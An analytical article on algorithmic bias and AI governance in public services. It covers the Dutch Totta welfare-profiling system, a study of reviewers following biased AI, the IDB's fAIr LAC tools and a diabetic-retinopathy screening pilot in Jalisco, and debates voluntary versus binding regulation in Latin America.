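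These figures are a decent argument for the system and its proportionality, since about 2,000 fewer people a year had to go through a check. Reviewers were also unusually well placed, with about three hours for each file. But the municipality chose not to consult welfare recipients about the assessment because it concerned fraud investigations, whereas Kalluri would presumably have consulted them first.

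In August 2020 Gemeente Nissewaard's data protection officer defended the system in *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*. The officer argued that, unlike SyRI, it covered only people on welfare, used far less information and replaced their names with codes. The officer saw no risk of unfair results for particular groups because Totta received no data on nationality, ethnicity, religion or health, which is again an argument for fairness through unawareness. But the software did use age and number of children, and tended to give higher scores to younger people and larger families.

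The municipality had also asked the Utrecht Data School for an ethical review. Nissewaard was the first of more than 30 public bodies the school had examined to receive no recommended changes.

A year later the municipality dropped the algorithm. The research organisation TNO had found that it gave different results from the same input, as the government told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). TNO also found it hard to check whether Totta was meeting the legal and procedural requirements, including those on transparency.

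The first finding seriously undermines a system that ranks people. Nissewaard's staff examined only the ten highest scores each quarter, so if a second run on the same data could produce a different list, some people were investigated partly by chance. Human review protected people from unfounded penalties, because an official could establish whether someone had hidden a car, but she could not tell whether that person belonged on the list. TNO's technical check revealed a fault that had apparently gone unnoticed in the ethical review, the privacy assessment and three years of casework.

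The government was less concerned, arguing that someone selected by a risk profile was in principle no worse off than someone selected for a random check and had the same rights to a hearing and an appeal. This argument is reasonable for a single check, but less convincing if the profile has an unequal impact, repeatedly selecting the same kinds of people. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that the harm from risk profiling is unevenly spread and likely to fall on already marginalised groups.

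No court appears to have ruled on the Totta system. TNO's findings concern the system's use in Nissewaard, so they may not apply to every council in the 2018 article. Profiling was more widespread. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) listed Brielle, Deventer and Goirle alongside Nissewaard as places that had made risk profiles of welfare recipients.

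The Netherlands now has a 65-page guide to fair profiling, which TNO helped write. According to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), the guide covers a system's purpose, data, testing and accountability, and addresses whether the system is effective as well as unbiased. Nissewaard would have had difficulty following its guidance on testing.

### What reviewers miss

The Dutch investigators were looking for fraud in individual files. An experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead examined whether reviewers can spot a biased recommendation. Its 1,400 participants, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair.

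The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment is direct evidence against assuming that a person in charge will notice bias, although it did not involve welfare officers or nurses, who may have different priorities.

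There is also a statistical reason to doubt it. If an official reviews 50 cases from the service with an overall error rate of 3.8%, 45 from the majority and five from the minority, her cases will contain on average about one error in each group. Even if she catches both, she cannot tell from her caseload that people in the minority face ten times the risk. To see that, someone has to compare the groups across thousands of cases.

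## Risks in health, education and work, and the proposed checks, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2023, Pombo said more about who should make that comparison and what they should use. In a 2021 keynote in Trinidad and Tobago, she was still mostly concerned with the bias itself. She wrote in the abstract for *The Road To A.I. For Social Good* that "all that glitters is not gold", and that anyone who wants to fight inequality with technology must first eliminate bias and incorporate ethics.

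She also planned to explain how bias exists before anyone collects data. For example, a clinic that opens only on weekday mornings sees few people who earn their living by the day. Its records may be completely accurate, but a system trained on them will have little data on those workers, and the remedy is to change the opening hours. Her demand to eliminate bias first is harder to defend, because a government that took it literally would never start using AI.

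### The risks post and the 2023 interview

Pombo published her IDB blog post on AI risks and solutions in late 2022. The post is undated, but IDB's *Gestión del conocimiento* page, which shows the blog's posts in order, lists it just before the round-up that closed 2022. She signed it alone, as coordinator of fAIr LAC, so it counts as her own view, as do the 2020 post and the 2023 interview.

Pombo names five risks. Personal data can leak, and companies or governments that hold the data can monitor people closely and then manipulate them. Models can underrepresent some groups, especially where access to health and education is at stake. People who see only ideas they already agree with become surer of them, and she considers this most dangerous among those who make public policy. An agency can also have the information it needs but no plan for acting on it, a risk that gets little attention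 in the AI debate but mattered in Jalisco.

In the April 2023 interview with Gadgerss, she compared AI to a mirror that will show the best and the worst of us. She said that unless people are very careful, AI could harm the disadvantaged, enrich the powerful and widen the gap between them. The comparison is slightly misleading because AI can amplify a bias as well as reflect it, as she acknowledged elsewhere in the interview.

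Some of Pombo's remarks about AI's limits are now out of date. She was reluctant to say that an era of AI had begun, citing the technology's relative newness and doubts about its accuracy and reliability. That reluctance no longer makes sense, because AI systems in December 2026 do long professional tasks and original research that no system could do in April 2023. Her remarks on bias, privacy and opacity hold up better because they never depended on AI being weak. IDB's *Responsible AI*, a May 2026 post not written by Pombo, still treats all three as current problems.

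### Health and education

In health, Pombo worries most about unequal care. If doctors have ordered fewer tests for patients from an ethnic minority, a model trained on the hospital's records may rate these patients as healthier and recommend even fewer tests.

Pombo also worries about diagnoses that nobody can explain, and wants health professionals to understand how a system reaches them. An explanation can help a doctor notice that the software reacted to a smudge on the image. But it can also be convincing and wrong, so the system's accuracy for the patients it will be used on matters more. A hospital can test that accuracy without understanding the software. Chile has done this with MIRAI, a model that predicts breast cancer risk, using data from tens of thousands of patients in its public health services, according to the IDB post.

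Pombo told Gadgerss that automated assessment in education could perpetuate bias against certain students. If teachers marked down the Spanish of children who speak Quechua at home, software trained on those marks will do the same.

Her other concern is that students will depend on the technology and fail to develop critical thinking. She offered no evidence for this, and in the same interview she praised AI for adapting lessons to each student. A school could test which effect is stronger with an exam taken without the software. If pupils who used it do better on homework but worse in the exam than pupils who did not, they have relied on it instead of learning. Vargas and Muente Kunigami list a similar risk, the loss of human skills, in the bank's 2025 framework. Better models could increase this risk, because people have less reason to practise a skill when the software is nearly always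 right.

### Jobs and hiring

Pombo prefers to say that AI will affect jobs rather than replace them. She said in the interview that, if things go well, lawyers who use AI will replace those who don't, but AI itself won't replace lawyers. She expected the largest effects in work such as processing data and writing or editing text. Later in the interview, though, she listed job replacement among the risks and called for plans to manage the transition.

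Her distinction offers limited reassurance, because people can lose their jobs even when AI only "affects" their profession. Suppose a firm has ten lawyers and AI lets each of them handle 50% more cases. If clients bring the same number of cases, the firm needs only seven lawyers, and three lose their jobs. To keep all ten busy, it must find 50% more work.

Most of the evidence on the region is about what could happen. Vargas and Muente Kunigami report that 16% of jobs in Mexico, 11% in Peru and 27% in Chile have a task exposure to generative AI of more than 40%. They describe Chile's figure as "a little better", which makes sense only if exposure is partly an opportunity. These figures don't measure how many people have lost work. They are also from 2024 or earlier, so they are probably too low for current systems. A review that Vargas and Muente Kunigami cite found that different ways of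 measuring exposure often lead to contradictory conclusions.

Pombo's list leaves out the bad jobs that AI creates. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a joint position of civil society and academic organisations, points out that the region supplies workers who label data and moderate content, often in precarious conditions, without labour protection or psychological support.

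Bias can also affect who gets a job. Pombo discussed this with Laura Ripani of the bank's Labor Markets Division in an undated IDB podcast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Perpetuate Gender Bias?* The episode focused on ethical data management as a way to close the gender gap at work.

The best-known case is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had been trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected this, but they could not be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project. No law had required the company to look for the problem, and the public learned of it only through press reports.

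The IDB post cites a more recent study by the bank, the OECD and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, which suggests that bias in systems that screen job candidates can go in either direction. These systems can exclude women from male-dominated occupations, or steer them into domestic and care work and so keep them there. This explains how the bias arises, but not how common it is among employers in the region. Human recruiters may not offer much protection, because professionals in the European experiment followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

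### The five fAIr LAC tools

In the 2022 post, Pombo proposes addressing these risks by setting clear protocols for each stage of a system's life. She recommends five free tools, which the bank calls *fAIr LAC a la mano*, or "fAIr LAC in a box". There is also an online course for officials who are new to AI.

| Tool | Who uses it | When | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment for government | Agency developing a system | Design and development | Main ethical risks, through a questionnaire |
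| Self-assessment for entrepreneurs | Companies that build AI or use it in their services | While building or using it | Ethical risks, again through questions |
| Project manager's manual | Official in charge of a decision-support project | From the first plan to monitoring | Whether the project is feasible, and the risks at each decision |
| Technical manual | Team building the model | From data preparation to monitoring | The quality of the data and the model |
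| Audit guide | Those who commission or carry out an audit | Mainly at deployment | Whether the system needs an audit, and how to do one |

The bank published the entrepreneurs' guide, *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*, in May 2021 and the audit guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, in April 2022. A two-page summary (IDB, 2022) lists the material that comes with the tools, such as checklists, a template for a feasibility workshop, and forms for describing the data and the model.

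A team uses the first four tools to examine its own work, but an audit can bring in someone from outside the team. According to the IDB, algorithmic audits cover a system's design, training data, accuracy, discrimination, privacy and security.

### An eye-screening project in Jalisco

RETINA-IA, a pilot project of fAIr LAC's hub in Jalisco, Mexico, screened 1,053 patients for diabetic retinopathy at three clinics in Guadalajara between August 2021 and March 2022. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can end in blindness but is treatable if doctors find it early. Only 6% of diabetic patients in Mexico are referred to an eye specialist. Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro (2023), who interviewed Pombo for their IDB case study of the pilot, *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética*, don't mention the team using any of the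 five tools, and the audit guide came out only after the pilot ended. What follows therefore tests which problems the tools could have found.

The project manager's manual would start with the problem and the plan, and both were good on paper. The need was clear, software could sort the photographs quickly, and an ophthalmologist would confirm each result. The team also addressed clinic staff's worries by promising that the project would not add to their work or endanger their jobs. The team arranged hospital appointments within a week for 241 people, but only 129 came. Some of the others had moved or died, and some weren't interested. This is Pombo's fifth risk, information without a sufficient plan, and a better algorithm would not have helped.

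The government self-assessment would cover consent and responsibility, both of which caused trouble in the real project. The state health ministry's research ethics committee had approved the project, but after work began the team realised that it hadn't fully settled the scope of patients' consent, who was legally responsible, or who would store the data. It then set up its own committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance. The team restricted access to the main database at this committee's suggestion. It also rewrote the consent form, which had not mentioned that future studies, including work on AI models, might use patients' data.

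The technical manual later covered the data. The team had planned to invite patients from the clinics' lists, but the lists were out of date, so doctors spread the word through WhatsApp groups, consultations and phone calls. This filled the clinics but probably favoured people already in touch with a doctor. The state government had its own models, trained mostly on images from other countries. To get immediate results at the clinics, the team instead used EyeArt, a commercial system cleared by the American drug regulator, at about US$9 per diagnosis. The self-assessment for entrepreneurs is meant for companies like EyeArt's supplier.

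An auditor would want to know about errors. Specialists judged that 306 patients needed a referral, and the software missed 20 of them. It also referred 190 of the 747 who didn't need one:

sensitivity = 286 / 306 = 93.5%

specificity = 557 / 747 = 74.6%

The first figure is high, but only 54 of the 306 had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages. The other 252 had lost an eye or had eyes that the specialists couldn't grade from the photographs. Tejerina and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 missed patients were among the 54, so the software could have found anywhere from 34 (63%) to all 54 of the advanced cases. Because most of the 306 weren't diagnosed with advanced retinopathy, their statement that about 29% of participants arrived with an eye condition they didn't know about is also too strong.

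In the pilot, specialists reviewed the images themselves, so they could catch the software's misses. Nobody would catch those misses if a larger programme saved money by showing specialists only the images that the software flagged. An auditor should also compare error rates for men and women. The committee had insisted on recording patients' sex, which the doctors hadn't planned to do, but the case study doesn't compare error rates by sex.

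The paper also projects a return of 9.5 pesos for every peso spent if the state extended the screening to seven clinics. The estimate covers ten years and 8,000 hypothetical patients, and 95% of the benefit comes from higher productivity. Nobody has yet measured how much sight the pilot saved.

### Whether the tools work

RETINA-IA is good evidence that outside scrutiny can change a project. But the change was due to a committee that the team set up after the project had begun, and the case study gives no sign that any of the five tools changed, delayed or stopped the system.

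Jalisco's other relevant pilot provides little evidence. According to IDB's *School dropout*, only 84 of every 100 pupils who start lower secondary school in Jalisco finish. The state government and Tecnológico de Monterrey wanted to profile pupils at risk and look for patterns in their records. The main obstacle was getting access to the data, and nothing suggests that an ethical check held the project back. The bank's page has no results.

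fAIr LAC also took part in at least one real audit, before the bank published its guide. In 2021 the initiative and the firm Eticas Consulting examined LAURA, a Brazilian AI system for health care, and the bank offers the final report as an example for others. LAURA's makers were partners of fAIr LAC and volunteered because they wanted to improve their product, as the IDB explains. The bank's description leaves unclear what they changed afterwards. In any case, a willing partner is an easy test. The developers who most need an audit are probably the least likely to ask for one.

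### Voluntary checks or binding rules

Pombo does not oppose regulation, but the remedies in her post are voluntary for agencies. In 2023 she told Gadgerss that unclear rules could discourage companies from investing in AI, and that Peru was well placed as one of eight Latin American countries working on a legal framework.

The bank's 2025 framework, to which Pombo contributed, goes further. In it, Vargas and Muente Kunigami call for data protection laws across the region and for regulators with the technical staff to enforce them. They also think independent ethics boards may be necessary, and they criticize existing national strategies as often well intended but unclear. Pombo does not necessarily share these positions.

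In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, a technical note for the IDB, Levy Yeyati (2025) compares laws with sanctions, voluntary standards and a mixture of the two. Voluntary standards are cheap and flexible but depend on people following them. Laws offer certainty but need a capable state, and the region scored 9% on monitoring in a 2023 index of digital government, against 44% for OECD countries. He therefore suggests starting with public registers of AI systems, clauses in government contracts and basic incident reporting, with compulsory audits later. He wants strict law for the most dangerous uses, such as biometric surveillance.

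This order is sensible, but in one table he gives education as an example of a low-risk use. That may be right for a vocabulary app but is wrong for a system that grades pupils, the use Pombo warned about. The European Union's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk.

The civil society and academic groups want binding rules sooner. In the July 2026 position, which draws on contributions from 30 organisations, Globethics and its co-signatories demand compulsory impact assessments before deployment, independent audits, and the power to suspend or withdraw a system that violates rights. They object to relying on developers to assess whether their own systems are trustworthy, as most of the fAIr LAC tools do. They would ban some uses, including predictive policing based on profiling and systems that decide on social benefits without meaningful human oversight, transparency and a way to appeal.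 In 2023 Pombo mentioned predicting and preventing crime as a current use of AI and did not list it among the risks.

The RETINA-IA project partly supports both sides. A compulsory assessment could have settled consent and responsibility before the first patient was photographed. But the project had already passed a formal ethics review in which the reviewers missed these gaps, and the team found and fixed them on its own initiative. This suggests that the effectiveness of a legal requirement depends on the people who carry it out. However, a law is mainly for teams that, unlike this one, do not want to find their mistakes.

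The bank is still investing in self-assessment. In April 2026 it sought a firm to rebuild the version for start-ups, according to ConnectAmericas' *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool* (2026). According to an IDB document, the wider project also includes certifications, which could be a real improvement if someone other than the company has to verify its answers.

A ministry could go further without waiting for a new law or regulator. It could write the manuals' questions into its contracts, require the supplier to report error rates for each group of local patients or pupils, and refuse to pay if the results are poor.
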